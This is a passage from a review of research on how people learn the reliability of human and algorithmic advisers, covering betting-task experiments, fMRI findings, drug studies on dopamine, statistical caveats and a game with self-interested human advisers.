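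These ratings are too close to 50%, but they are in the right order and each is on the correct side of 50%. A participant who bet for every adviser rated above 50% and against the rest would lose nothing because of the error. The ratings also fit with Boorman and colleagues' remark that the sequential model learned the advisers' abilities quickly and accurately, since an error of eight percentage points is hard to see after 15 trials.

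The bias is harmful when an adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the learner. Take the two forecasters from the beginning, one right on seven mornings out of ten and the other on five. Suppose the follower agreed with the better forecaster on five mornings and with the worse one on nine, perhaps because the follower and the worse forecaster read the same newspaper. The sequential estimates are 13/22, or 0.59, for the better forecaster and 15/22, or 0.68, for the worse one, so the follower picks the wrong forecaster even after seeing every result. More mornings would not help if the rates stayed the same, because the estimates would settle at 60% and 70%. People who never see results can judge advisers only by agreement, a more serious problem that researchers have studied separately.

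### Different credit for people and algorithms

Boorman and colleagues modeled each bet using the same adviser's last five predictions to find out how participants departed from the best strategy. Participants bet more often for advisers who had recently been right, and the most recent predictions mattered most. Across all trials, participants treated people and algorithms alike. A difference appeared only when the researchers separated predictions a participant probably agreed with from those they probably disagreed with.

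| Effect of agreement on later bets | People | Algorithms | People minus algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| After correct predictions | t = 2.1 | t below 1 | t = 2.0 |
| After incorrect predictions | t = 2.75 | t = 6.29 | t = −2.06 |

A t value is the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty. With 25 participants, it has to be above about 2.06 or below about -2.06 to pass the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The effect of agreement depended on both the result and the kind of adviser, and the evidence for this overall pattern was somewhat stronger than the evidence for most of its parts (F = 7.65, p of about 0.01).

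A person who predicted correctly gained a lot of credit if the participant had agreed and hardly any if the participant had disagreed, as the sequential model implies with its values of 0.75 and 0.50. An algorithm that predicted correctly gained about the same credit either way, as it would if only results counted. The sequential model treats people and algorithms identically, so it seems to describe how participants credit people better than how they credit algorithms.

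Incorrect predictions are harder to interpret because the paper describes the finding in two ways. The first is that participants penalized algorithms more than people for mistakes the participants had disagreed with. The second is that they penalized people less than algorithms for mistakes they would have made too. To connect the regression with the learning models, the researchers fitted a prediction-error rule with eight learning rates, one for each combination of agreement, result and kind of adviser. The fitted rates support the second description. When participants agreed with a prediction that proved incorrect, the learning rate was lower for people than for algorithms, so estimates of a person's expertise fell less. When they agreed with a prediction that proved correct, the rate was higher for people. The differences after disagreement were notably smaller.

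On this reading, when participants had agreed with an adviser, they gave people more credit than algorithms for being right and less blame for being wrong. In Caltech's account, Erie Boorman called this leniency a "benefit of the doubt". According to the same account, participants marked algorithms down for errors whether or not they had agreed with them. That is hard to reconcile with the regression, in which agreement had its largest effect (t = 6.29) on bets after an algorithm's mistakes.

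The eight learning rates were too many to estimate for each person, so the researchers fitted one set to the whole group, after seeing the regression results. The rates help to interpret the pattern but are not a second test of it.

### Why agreement might count at all

Boorman and colleagues suggest that participants thought the advisers were tracking the asset much as the participants themselves were. This would have been reasonable, since they were told more or less that in the instructions.

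Under that belief, agreement can even be better evidence than results. Suppose everyone can see that the asset has a 70% chance of rising. A skilled adviser predicts a rise every time, while an unskilled one tosses a coin, so the skilled adviser is twice as likely to predict a rise. Whichever adviser predicts it, the asset still has a 30% chance of falling. The result is therefore no evidence of who is skilled, and the pure simulation model is the right one.

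Whether to learn from agreement or from results depends on what the learner thinks the adviser knows. Agreement shows that advisers used the evidence sensibly if they have only the evidence the learner has, but only results can show that they know things the learner doesn't. Participants couldn't tell which was true, so it was reasonable to use both. Doing so was a mistake only by the standard of a random process that the researchers had hidden from them.

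One difficulty with this explanation is that participants who fully worked out the consequences of what they had been told should have behaved like the full model, which fitted worst of the four. They may have held the belief but applied it only approximately. The belief also does not explain why participants treated people and algorithms differently, because they had been told that both were tracking the asset.

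The researchers suggest that perceived similarity explains that difference. Participants probably saw the human advisers as more like themselves, and so sympathised more with choices they would have made too. A shared mistake then looks like a reasonable judgement that went wrong. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that people feel more similar to human advisers than to algorithms, and that perceived similarity strongly affects whether people take advice. But the 2013 experiment did not measure similarity, and participants knew that the faces were not those of the forecasters. For the explanation to hold, they would have had to feel more similar to people in general than to programs.

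Fenneman and colleagues also describe another possible explanation, the perfect automation schema. Some people expect machines to be faultless, so a machine's mistake shocks them more. This could explain why algorithms were penalised more for errors, but not why correct algorithms gained so little from agreeing with participants. Similarity explains both, which is fairly weak evidence in its favour because the researchers proposed the similarity explanation after seeing the pattern.

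### How firm the asymmetry is

The evidence that participants credited people and algorithms differently is much weaker than the evidence that they used agreement. Boorman and colleagues report p < 0.05 for both direct comparisons (t = 2.0 and t = −2.06), but a conventional two-sided test gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.05.

The researchers tested for the pattern in each half of the experiment and report p = 0.046 for the first half and p = 0.008 for the second. These one-sided values count only differences in the expected direction, and the two-sided value for the first half would be 0.09. One-sided tests are defensible when checking a pattern already found in the full data. But both halves come from the same 25 people, so although the check shows that the effect was fairly steady over time, it doesn't show that other people would have it.

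The researchers did not ask participants which way they thought the asset would go on trials with an adviser, so they inferred agreement too. They used a model of how each person learned about the asset, the same kind of volatility-tracking model that Behrens and colleagues had used. On the 44 trials where participants did make their own predictions, the model matched 80% of those predictions.

If one label in five is wrong, some trials labelled "agreed" were really disagreements, and vice versa. Random errors at that rate would shrink the measured effect of agreement to roughly 60% of its true size. A more serious problem is that participants may often have had no opinion. They did not need one to bet on an adviser, and some may have stopped following the asset on trials where they did so. It would be better to ask participants for their opinion, as in the dots task of *Preferences for advisor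 agreement and accuracy*, a series of nine experiments. Participants in that task answer before they see the advice, so it is known whether they agree with the adviser.

### Later experiments

No later study seems to have directly repeated the comparison, with people and algorithms making matched predictions that could agree or disagree with participants' own opinions. Several come close to repeating one part of it.

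Leong and Zaki adapted the betting task but used only human advisers, who were right 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Their 26 participants learned to rank the advisers correctly but were too generous, betting for the 50% adviser on 67% of trials. At the end, they estimated the advisers' accuracy at 81%, 58% and 21%.

The sequential model cannot produce these numbers. An adviser who is right half the time also agrees with the participant half the time, however accurate the participant is, so the model's estimate for him would be 50%. If participants are right 55% of the time, its estimates for the other two would be about 64% and 36%. The reported figures are further from 50% than the true ones, whereas the model predicts they should be closer. This counts against a strong bias towards agreement, at least in what people say about advisers. It is not conclusive, because participants gave the figures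 after another phase of the experiment in which they heard the advice before making their own forecasts, so they were often agreeing with advisers because they had decided to follow them.

Leong and Zaki attribute their results to a different bias. They estimated that participants began with an average expectation of 0.62 and then discounted evidence against their current belief about an adviser. In their model, the discount is the distance between the current estimate and 0.5. If the estimate is 0.70, the learner treats a wrong prediction as 80% a mistake and 20% a success. This model described 19 of the 26 participants better than plain Bayesian learning did.

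In a second experiment, researchers gave different star ratings to two advisers who were each right half the time. Participants bet for the three-star adviser on 76% of trials and for the two-star adviser on 42%, even though they saw equally good results from both.

In Leong and Zaki's model the learner favours evidence that fits an opinion about the adviser, whereas in Boorman and colleagues' 2013 model the learner favours advice that fits an opinion about the asset. People could easily do both. Neither study shows how much of its result the other bias would explain, because Leong and Zaki did not include agreement in their models, and Boorman and colleagues assumed that everyone started out thinking every level of adviser ability was equally likely.

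Fenneman and colleagues compared people and algorithms using a larger sample. Their 103 participants decided whether to invest in funds run by human or algorithmic managers, whose returns were nearly identical. On average, participants invested equally often in both. Forty-five favoured the humans, 46 the algorithms and 12 neither. Participants also revised their forecasts for both kinds of manager similarly, on average, after seeing a return. Those who avoided algorithms did lower their forecasts for them more after disappointing returns, but the effect was small, at roughly 0.07 percentage points per round for a typical difference between participants, on a scale from −6% to +6%.

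The kind of manager that participants met first made a bigger difference. Those who started with an algorithm later invested in algorithms more often, by 6.9 percentage points, and those who started with a human invested in them less often, by 3.3 points. A preference that can be reversed by the order of presentation is probably not a fixed feature of how people learn about machines. The experiment could not test the asymmetry itself, because the managers produced returns but made no predictions for participants to agree with.

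Trudel, Lockwood and colleagues (2023) compared human advisers with objects in *Neural activity tracking identity and confidence in social information*. In one version of their task, 24 participants learned how accurately advisers could point to a hidden flower. In the other, they learned how far fruit fell from various trees, with the same statistics. Participants' judgements of the advisers were closer to the truth than their judgements of the trees and changed less from one trial to the next. Participants could not form their own opinions about where the target was, so their judgements could not depend on whether advisers agreed with them. People may therefore hold steadier beliefs about human sources for reasons unrelated to agreement, but a comparison with trees is weak evidence about how people judge algorithms that make predictions.

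Attitudes to algorithms may also have changed since 2013. The 189 participants in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* gave algorithmic advisers higher initial trust ratings than human experts (4.79 against 4.44). *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that people offered more money for an algorithm's stock forecasts than for those of financial experts or peers, although the algorithm's forecasts were no better. Neither result concerns agreement, but if the 2013 asymmetry arose because algorithms seemed strange, it could well be smaller among people who now consult them every day.

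## What brain activity shows about tracking people and algorithms

Participants in the 2013 betting task made every bet inside an fMRI scanner. If they learned as the sequential model describes, they should use an estimate of the adviser's expertise when they bet, compute an agreement-based error when the prediction appears, and compute an outcome-based error when the result appears. Boorman and colleagues looked for brain activity that varied with each quantity at the right moment, and tested whether that activity differed depending on whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm.

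### Separating expertise from money

Someone who thinks highly of an adviser usually expects to win money by following the advice, so a brain region that seems to track expertise may track only expected reward. The betting task separates the two because participants could also bet against advisers. Betting for an adviser who is right 70% of the time wins a dollar on 70% of trials and loses one on the rest, for an average gain of 40 cents. Betting against an adviser who is right 30% of the time earns the same 40 cents. Expected reward is therefore equal for the best and worst advisers, and lowest for those near 50%.

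The prediction errors for reward and expertise can also differ. When a participant bets against an adviser who turns out to be right, the adviser has done better than expected, but the participant has lost a dollar. The researchers put the reward and expertise quantities into the same regression, so they counted a region as tracking expertise only if reward could not explain its activity.

As in earlier studies, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked expected reward during the bet, and activity in the striatum tracked reward prediction errors when the result appeared. This agreement suggests that the model's trial-by-trial estimates were roughly right.

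### Three signals in one trial

The expertise signals appeared mostly in other regions, which differed from one moment to the next.

| Moment | Quantity from the sequential model | Regions where activity rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| The participant bets | Estimate of the adviser's expertise | Rostromedial prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate gyrus, precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex |
| The prediction appears | Size of the agreement-based error | Right temporoparietal junction, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, right superior temporal sulcus, premotor cortex |
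| The result appears | Size of the outcome-based error | Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, lateral precuneus |

The rostromedial prefrontal cortex is at the very front of the brain, near the midline, and the precuneus is towards the back. The anterior cingulate gyrus is the ridge where activity tracked the adviser's volatility in the 2008 experiment. In the betting task, as participants decided how to bet, activity in all these regions rose with the adviser's estimated expertise, whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm.

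The signal in the rostromedial prefrontal cortex was stronger in participants whose bets the sequential model described better. The correlation was 0.49 for people and 0.54 for algorithms. Boorman and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal matters for behaviour. They may be right, but the model's fit depends largely on how consistently someone bets. Attentive participants would probably have both a better fit and a clearer signal, even if the region had no influence on their bets. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 25 participants.

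An agreement-based error takes several steps to work out. Suppose a participant expects the asset to rise and thinks the adviser is right 70% of the time. If the adviser predicts a fall, the participant has to compare that prediction with their own, count it as wrong (0), and subtract the 0.70 they expected, which gives an error of −0.70. If the adviser had agreed, the error would have been +0.30. Activity in the temporoparietal junction and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which belong to the mentalizing network, followed the size of this error. Boorman and colleagues suggest that participants were simulating their own choice to judge the adviser's.

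The regions that responded to outcome-based errors are better known for executive control, the ability to direct attention and keep track of a task. The researchers also fitted a version of the sequential model in which people could give different weights to agreement and results. Participants who relied more on results had a stronger dorsolateral prefrontal response to outcome-based errors, with correlations of 0.58 for people and 0.48 for algorithms. These correlations are more informative than those with overall fit, since being attentive does not explain why someone would favour results over agreement. However, the paper describes the measure of reliance inconsistently, as a relative weight in the main text and as a difference in fit between two models in a figure legend.

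The signal at the moment of the prediction is the most interesting of the three for the theory, because a participant who judged advisers only by results would have no reason to compare the adviser's prediction with their own. Activity that reflects this comparison therefore supports the behavioural evidence that participants used agreement to judge advisers. It does not prove that they changed their opinion of the adviser at that moment, because people can notice a disagreement without thinking worse of the other person.

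### Where people and algorithms differed

Boorman and colleagues found no brain region specific to learning about people or algorithms. A difference appeared only when they searched for the pattern seen in the bets, in which participants who had agreed with a prediction gave people more credit and less blame than algorithms. They took the effect of agreement on brain responses to outcome-based errors after correct predictions, subtracted its effect after incorrect ones, and compared that difference between people and algorithms.

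Two regions showed such a difference: the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which is above the eye socket, and the medial prefrontal cortex. Participants with a larger asymmetry in their bets also tended to have a larger one in the orbitofrontal cortex (r = 0.55). Earlier studies had linked both regions to credit assignment, or working out which choice led to a reward. People may therefore use the same regions to decide whether an adviser's success was due to skill. The medial prefrontal difference seemed to come mainly from tracking people and the orbitofrontal one mainly from tracking algorithms, but this contrast was not statistically significant.

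The comparison is demanding for a sample of 25 participants because it splits 88 trials with people and 88 with algorithms into four kinds each, leaving an average of 22 trials per kind. The comparison and the behavioural asymmetry also depend on the same inferred opinions about the asset, so errors in those inferences would affect both.

### Whether the scanner missed a difference

In a sample of 25, finding no region specific to people is only weak evidence that none exists.

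Trudel and colleagues compared human advisers with fruit trees and found that activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior temporoparietal junction followed participants' confidence in the advisers more closely than their confidence in the trees (p = 0.019 and p = 0.03). The researchers had chosen both regions in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. Patterns of activity across the voxels of each region also distinguished one adviser from another better than they distinguished one tree from another (p = 0.036).

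The two results are compatible if these regions respond to anything that appears to make judgements. The algorithms in the 2013 experiment made explicit predictions, as the people did, and Boorman and colleagues suggest that this may be why both engaged the same regions. Trees make no predictions, so an experiment with people, algorithms and trees in the same task could test this explanation.

*Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others*, which analysed data from 21 people, found a smaller difference between regions. Activity in the temporoparietal junction followed the model's estimates of confidence only when participants were judging somebody else. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, activity fell as confidence in another person rose, but tended to rise with confidence in oneself. These results make the temporoparietal junction the better candidate for a region involved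 specifically in judging other people, though the statistical evidence for the contrast was weak (p = 0.049).

### The dispute over a separate social learning system

Some theories of cultural evolution hold that humans have mechanisms specialised for learning from other people, and that natural selection produced them because members of a group benefit from learning from each other. The opposing view is that people learn from others with the same mechanisms they use to learn from anything else, and that only the information is social.

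Supporters of a specialised system can point to the separate brain regions in the 2008 experiment and to research on personality. *Dopaminergic challenge dissociates learning from primary versus secondary sources of information* (Rybicki, Sowden and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which social dominance, the tendency to seek power over others, predicted how people learned from social information but not how they learned from their own rewards. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on rhesus monkeys, described in *Seven computations of the social brain* (Molapour, Hagan and colleagues, 2021). Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex disrupted the monkeys' learning about what rewarded others, but not about what rewarded themselves.

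One reason to think social learning uses ordinary learning processes is that the same prediction-error equations describe social and non-social learning. Social learning also often involves brain regions rich in dopamine, a chemical messenger. In animals, bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. Rybicki and colleagues cite a study in which prediction errors about an adviser varied with genetic differences that affect the dopamine system. The meta-analysis *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty* pooled the locations that imaging studies had reported for prediction errors. Social and non-social errors overlapped in the striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex. Parts of the striatum were more likely to respond to non-social errors, but no region was more likely to respond to social ones.

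The meta-analysis is good evidence that no large brain region is devoted to social prediction errors, but weaker evidence against small ones. Locations pooled from different studies are too imprecise to separate neighbouring structures such as the cingulate gyrus and sulcus.

The two positions are also closer than they sound. Separate brain regions could carry out the same computation, one region for people and another for everything else. Whether that counts as having a specialised system for people depends on whether such a system needs its own computation or only its own region.

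### Two drug studies

If learning from advice and learning from rewards both depend on dopamine, a drug that alters dopamine signalling should change both. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* reports a test of this in 102 people using methylphenidate, which raises levels of dopamine and the related messenger noradrenaline. Participants raised their learning rates in volatile periods more on the drug than on a placebo, but the effect was significant only for learning from their own experience.

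The experiment had a control that the 2008 study lacked. As Rybicki and colleagues explain, the second source of information was social for one group and a set of rigged roulette wheels for the other. The drug had no detectable effect on learning from either, so the result may reflect that both sources were secondary rather than that social learning has a separate system. But the study could not show that learning from people ever depends on the same chemistry as learning from rewards, because participants' own experience was always the main source.

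Rybicki and colleagues designed their experiment to supply that missing case. They split 43 people into two groups. The first group did the 2008 task with small changes, choosing between a blue and a green box while a thin red frame marked the majority choice of four earlier participants. For the second group, the researchers swapped the roles of box and frame. A large red box showed what the earlier participants had chosen, then thin blue and green frames appeared, and the participant decided whether to go with or against that choice. A tick or a cross then showed whether the earlier participants had been right, which let the participant infer the correct colour.

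Participants were scheduled to do 120 trials on each of two days, once after 2.5 mg of haloperidol and once after a placebo. Haloperidol blocks D2 receptors, one type of dopamine receptor. Neither the participants nor the staff testing them knew which capsule was which. The main analysis covers the 31 people who finished both days and did better than chance, 15 in the first group and 16 in the second.

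The table gives the average learning rates across both groups and the rates that would have worked best in the task. The primary source is the one participants bet on directly, either the colours or the earlier participants' choice.

| Source and period | Best rate | Placebo | Haloperidol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, stable | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Primary, volatile | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Secondary, stable | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
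| Secondary, volatile | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Haloperidol lowered learning rates for the primary source (p = 0.040) and did not significantly change those for the secondary source (p = 0.098). The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.009). This difference did not depend on which source was social (p = 0.754), and a Bayesian analysis favoured models without such a dependence by a factor of about 7.5, which by convention is moderate evidence.

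When other people's choices were the main source of information, the drug slowed social learning about as much as it slowed learning from rewards in the other group. Rybicki and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had mistaken a difference between primary and secondary sources for a difference between individual and social learning.

The evidence that haloperidol affects learning from primary sources is stronger than the evidence that it does not affect learning from secondary ones, because learning rates for the secondary source rose. On the square-root scale that the researchers used for their tests, those rates rose by 0.047, while rates for the primary source fell by 0.058. The rise in secondary rates was not significant by itself, but it accounts for nearly half of the significant difference between the two changes.

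The drug also did not make participants noticeably worse at the task: they chose correctly on 61% of trials with the placebo and 60% with haloperidol. One reason may be that they had been learning too fast from the primary source, and the drug brought their average rate closer to the best one. The table also shows that, with the placebo, learning rates for the primary source were higher in stable periods than in volatile ones, the reverse of what the 2007 model predicts. The overall effect of volatility was not significant, so this may be noise, but the experiment does not support the idea that people learn faster when things are changing.

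### What makes a source primary

In *The devil is in the task structure*, a commentary on the experiment, Nafcha and Hertz (2022) object that Rybicki and colleagues changed several things at once when they swapped the two sources. The primary source appeared first, stood out more on the screen, and was what participants chose and got feedback about. Any one of these might explain why learning from it depended on dopamine. Rybicki and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

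Nafcha and Hertz suggest that the link between choice and feedback may be what matters. Someone who bets on the group and sees a tick learns directly that the group was right, but has to infer what this implies about the colours. However, they note that learning by this sort of inference still seemed to involve dopamine in an earlier study with only one source of information, which is a difficulty for their suggestion.

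The 2013 betting task is also relevant because participants bet directly on the adviser. Boorman and colleagues found reward errors in the striatum, but errors about expertise appeared elsewhere. If learning about primary sources always depended on the usual reward-learning regions, the expertise errors should have appeared in the striatum too. This does not refute the primary-source account, because the search used only the size of expertise errors and would probably have missed a region where activity rises for good surprises and falls for bad ones. But it suggests that making an adviser the main thing to learn about is not enough to make the brain treat expertise as another kind of reward.

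Drug studies cannot establish where learning takes place. Haloperidol acts throughout the brain, so it could equally affect two separate systems that both use dopamine. Rybicki and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because dopamine receptors are unevenly distributed and the drug should affect some regions more than others. They also allow that social learning may depend more on other chemical messengers, such as serotonin.

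### Human and machine advice in the scanner

*Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2016) compared the two kinds of adviser in a more practical task. Twenty-four people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, with advice to "search" or "clear" each bag. Half believed the advice came from a human expert, and half believed it came from an expert machine. The advice was right only 60% of the time and recommended searching nine bags out of ten, although only half contained a knife. Participants started with $40 and lost 30 cents for each mistake. Ten other people who worked without advice were more accurate than either group.

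In the second half, participants with the human adviser accepted bad advice less often than those with the machine. The researchers had expected participants to lose faith in the machine faster. The reported p-value of 0.040 comes from a one-sided test, which is hard to justify when the result goes against the prediction. The two-sided value is about 0.08.

Before the task, participants thought the human adviser was more reliable than the machine, and they put the human's reliability well above the true 60%. Their ratings of the human then fell, perhaps simply because they had started higher.

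When participants were deciding about bad advice in the first half, several brain regions were more active in the human-adviser group, including the precuneus and the left temporoparietal junction. This could mean that people process human advice differently, but it could also reflect disappointment, since the groups had different expectations from the start and a bigger disappointment could produce more activity in the same regions with either kind of adviser. Each group also had only 12 people. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its participants' ideas about expert machines date from before chatbots.

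*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) examined how people respond to the accuracy of automated systems, without a human for comparison. The study recruited 30 people and analysed data from 28. Participants heard ten-second song excerpts in three blocks of 60. Before each excerpt, a recommendation system predicted whether they would like it. One system was right 80% of the time, one 50% and one 20%, judged by ratings the participants had given about three months earlier.

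Participants rated the 80% accurate system as more trustworthy than the 50% one, and the 50% one as more trustworthy than the 20% one. There was no sign that these ratings changed after the first ten songs. This ranking makes sense for stated trust, although the 20% system was as useful as the 80% one to anyone who reversed its predictions.

The researchers argue that participants implicitly learned the reversal. In their prediction-error model, participants came to expect more from songs they were told they would dislike than from songs they were told they would like. This is weak evidence, because the model calculated those expectations from participants' ratings after hearing each song. It would produce a reversal for anyone who still preferred the same songs as three months earlier, even if they had ignored the recommendations.

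Pupil size is better evidence. When the 80% system predicted that people would dislike a song, their pupils were wider while they listened if they liked it. When the 20% system made the same prediction, their pupils were wider if they disliked the song. Pupils therefore widened when a system departed from its usual pattern, which would be very unlikely unless participants had learned that pattern.

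The team also recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). When a recommendation appeared, slow rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second over the front of the head were weaker for the 80% system than for the other two, which did not differ reliably. The researchers link these rhythms to uncertainty and the need to monitor a task. If uncertainty alone were responsible, the rhythms should have been as weak for the 20% system as for the 80% one, because both are equally predictable. The pattern fits low trust at least as well as it fits uncertainty.

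### Prediction errors and surprise

Boorman and colleagues looked for brain activity that tracked the size of each prediction error, regardless of its direction. If a participant thinks an adviser is right 70% of the time, the size is 0.30 when the adviser is right and 0.70 when the adviser is wrong. Statisticians measure surprise as the negative logarithm of an event's probability, which here gives 0.51 bits for a correct prediction and 1.74 bits for a wrong one. Both measures are larger for less expected events, and they correlated at 0.98 in the experiment, so the researchers could not distinguish them using the scans.

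This matters because people can be surprised without changing their minds. A region that responds to surprise might direct attention to the screen while the estimate of expertise changes elsewhere in the brain, or does not change at all. Boorman and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, and also suggest that the signals reflect how much a belief is changing.

As a learner gains experience, an error of a given size changes their estimate less. For someone who counts results, an error of 0.50 moves the estimate by 0.17 on the first trial but by only 0.03 after 15 results. An experiment that followed each adviser for much longer could therefore test whether a brain region responds to the size of the error or to the size of the change it causes.

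### Small samples and lenient thresholds

A typical scan covers about 50,000 voxels, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, and researchers run a statistical test on each. Boorman and colleagues used a first threshold of Z = 2.3 for their main expertise results. Pure noise exceeds that threshold about 1% of the time, so roughly 500 of 50,000 voxels would pass by chance. Researchers therefore keep only clusters of neighbouring voxels that are too large to be likely by chance. This works only if the software correctly estimates how large clusters of noise tend to be.

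Anders Eklund and colleagues reported in 2016 that several common programs for analysing brain scans produced too many false positives. Their paper set off a long argument, and Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) responded to criticisms of it in *Cluster failure revisited*. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in the commentary *Cluster failure*, add that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the images.

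The problem is particularly bad with a first threshold of p = 0.01, which is close to the one in the 2013 study. For example, in a study of depression, *Different spatial patterns of brain atrophy and global functional connectivity impairments*, none of the original results survived the correction when the researchers repeated their analysis at p = 0.001, though a different statistical method recovered some of them.

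*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction for testing many voxels at once. Boorman and colleagues did correct for this in their 2013 study, and they chose the voxels for each participant's follow-up analyses using data from the other participants. Still, the chance that any one region in their results is a false positive is probably higher than readers would infer from the stated 5%.

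The findings are more reliable for regions that other studies also found. A 2008 experiment had found the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, and Trudel and colleagues identified them again in tests that did not depend on cluster size. Neither experiment provides comparable support for the dorsolateral prefrontal response to outcome-based errors.

A larger study with a stricter threshold supports a role for the medial prefrontal cortex. Hofmans and van den Bos (2025), in *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, analysed scans from 58 people with an initial threshold of Z = 3.1. Participants estimated the share of mushrooms in a forest that were blue, saw another person's estimate and confidence, and could then revise their own estimate. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when participants were unsure,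 when the other person was confident, and when participants changed their belief more.

This is a partial replication at best. Participants never saw the right answers, and they did not have to learn how reliable anyone was, because the other person stated their confidence. The change in belief was also larger when the other person was more confident, so it is hard to tell whether the region responds to the change in belief or to the other person's confidence.

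### From a brain region to a mental process

Boorman and colleagues interpret activity in the mentalizing network as a sign that participants were simulating a choice. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is only as reliable as the link between the two. Li, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making*, note that researchers have associated the right temporoparietal junction with general attention as well as with social behaviour. An adviser who unexpectedly disagrees would attract attention, so activity there may reflect attention rather than thinking about the adviser's mind. Boorman and colleagues also mention that some of the network's regions are active in memory, imagination and navigation.

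In stimulation studies, researchers alter a region's activity through the skull to test whether learning depends on that region. The evidence is best for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Kang, Moisa and colleagues (2024), in *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning*, made this region less excitable with magnetic pulses and concluded that it helps people learn how predictable another person's actions are. Wittmann, Trudel and colleagues (2021), in *Causal manipulation of self-other mergence in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex*, used stimulation to show that the region plays a causal part in a bias in how people estimate ability. People who are doing well overestimate those they are working with and underestimate their competitors.

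Results for the right temporoparietal junction are more mixed. Li and colleagues found that electrical stimulation made people more generous to a charity and more consistent in how they divided money. In *Online HD-tRNS Over the Right Temporoparietal Junction Modulates Social Inference*, repeated stimulation led participants to see a secretly competitive virtual partner as less human and less cooperative. But *No Change in Social Decision-Making Following Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Blair-West, Hoy and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on how 34 volunteers responded to unfair offers of money. The three experiments used different tasks and two forms of stimulation, so it is difficult to say why only two of them found an effect.

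The 2013 results suggest that the right temporoparietal junction supports updates based on agreement and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex supports updates based on results, but no stimulation study seems to have tested this. If each region is needed for its kind of update, disrupting the temporoparietal junction should make people judge advisers more by results, and disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex should make them judge advisers more by agreement with their own opinions.

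## Advisers whose motives differ or change

The learners described so far estimate how often an adviser is right, but not why the adviser is sometimes wrong. People often can't work out the reason from a record of right and wrong advice alone, as in the earlier example of two advisers who were both right 66% of the time.

Suppose an adviser has private information that is right 80% of the time and passes it on truthfully with probability *h*. Otherwise the adviser recommends the opposite. The advice is then correct with probability

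0.8 × *h* + 0.2 × (1 − *h*) = 0.2 + 0.6 × *h*

| Adviser | Advice correct | Best response | Listener correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, always truthful | 80% | Follow | 80% |
| Informed, always misleading | 20% | Do the opposite | 80% |
| Uninformed | 50% | Ignore | 50% |
| Informed, misleads at random half the time | 50% | Ignore | 50% |
| Informed, truthful for 50 trials, then misleading for 50 | 50% | Follow, then do the opposite | Up to 80% |

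Listeners can reverse advice that is reliably wrong, as in the betting task, but random advice is useless whether it comes from ignorance or malice. The last three advisers in the table are each correct 50% of the time, but a listener who notices when the last one changes can still do well.

A record far below 50% strongly suggests that the adviser knows something. An informed adviser who always misleads is about seven times as likely as someone tossing a coin to give exactly eight wrong answers out of ten. Such a record does not prove bad intentions, since an honest adviser with a backwards theory would produce the same one. To judge intentions, a listener needs other evidence, such as what the adviser stands to gain.

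### A game with a self-interested adviser

In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) gave advisers a reason to switch between helping and misleading players. They randomly paired 32 men as players and advisers. Unlike in the 2008 experiment, both people were real participants and the experimenters deceived nobody.

On each of 192 trials, the player predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25 in favour of one colour. The adviser sat opposite and received a more reliable hint about the result, which was right 80% of the time. He then held up a blue or green card.

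A correct prediction added a point to the player's score, and a wrong or missed one took a point away. The player earned a bonus of 10 Swiss francs for finishing above 65 points and 20 for finishing above 115. The adviser earned 20 francs if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and 10 francs if he finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had reason to help until the player's score reached 35, and then to mislead him. If the player noticed and got above 50, the adviser had reason to help again until the score reached 95, so that he could still earn the smaller payment. Players knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that these could change, but not what they were.

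A player who always picked the more likely colour on the pie chart would be right 65% of the time and finish with about 58 points, just short of the first bonus, while one who always followed a truthful adviser would finish with about 115. A player who was sure the adviser was honest should have followed him on every trial, because truthful advice favoured a colour by 4 to 1 and the pie chart never favoured one by more than 3 to 1.

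In interviews afterwards, nine of the 16 advisers said they changed their strategy as the incentives changed. Their advice was right 74% of the time. By the formula above, an adviser who is right that often passes on his information truthfully on about 90% of trials, so even these advisers misled players less than one might expect from the design. Four others said they had tried to help throughout, mostly because they thought it fair for both people to earn something. Their advice was right 85% of the time.

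The remaining three set out to confuse the player from the start, and they were the only advisers to reach their 20-franc range. Their advice was right 56% of the time, which is close to random, although the paper sometimes calls them misleading. If they had lied consistently, they would have been right about 20% of the time, and the players could have learned to do the opposite of what they advised.

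### Three levels of belief

To model what the players learned, the researchers used the hierarchical Gaussian filter, a Bayesian model with three levels.

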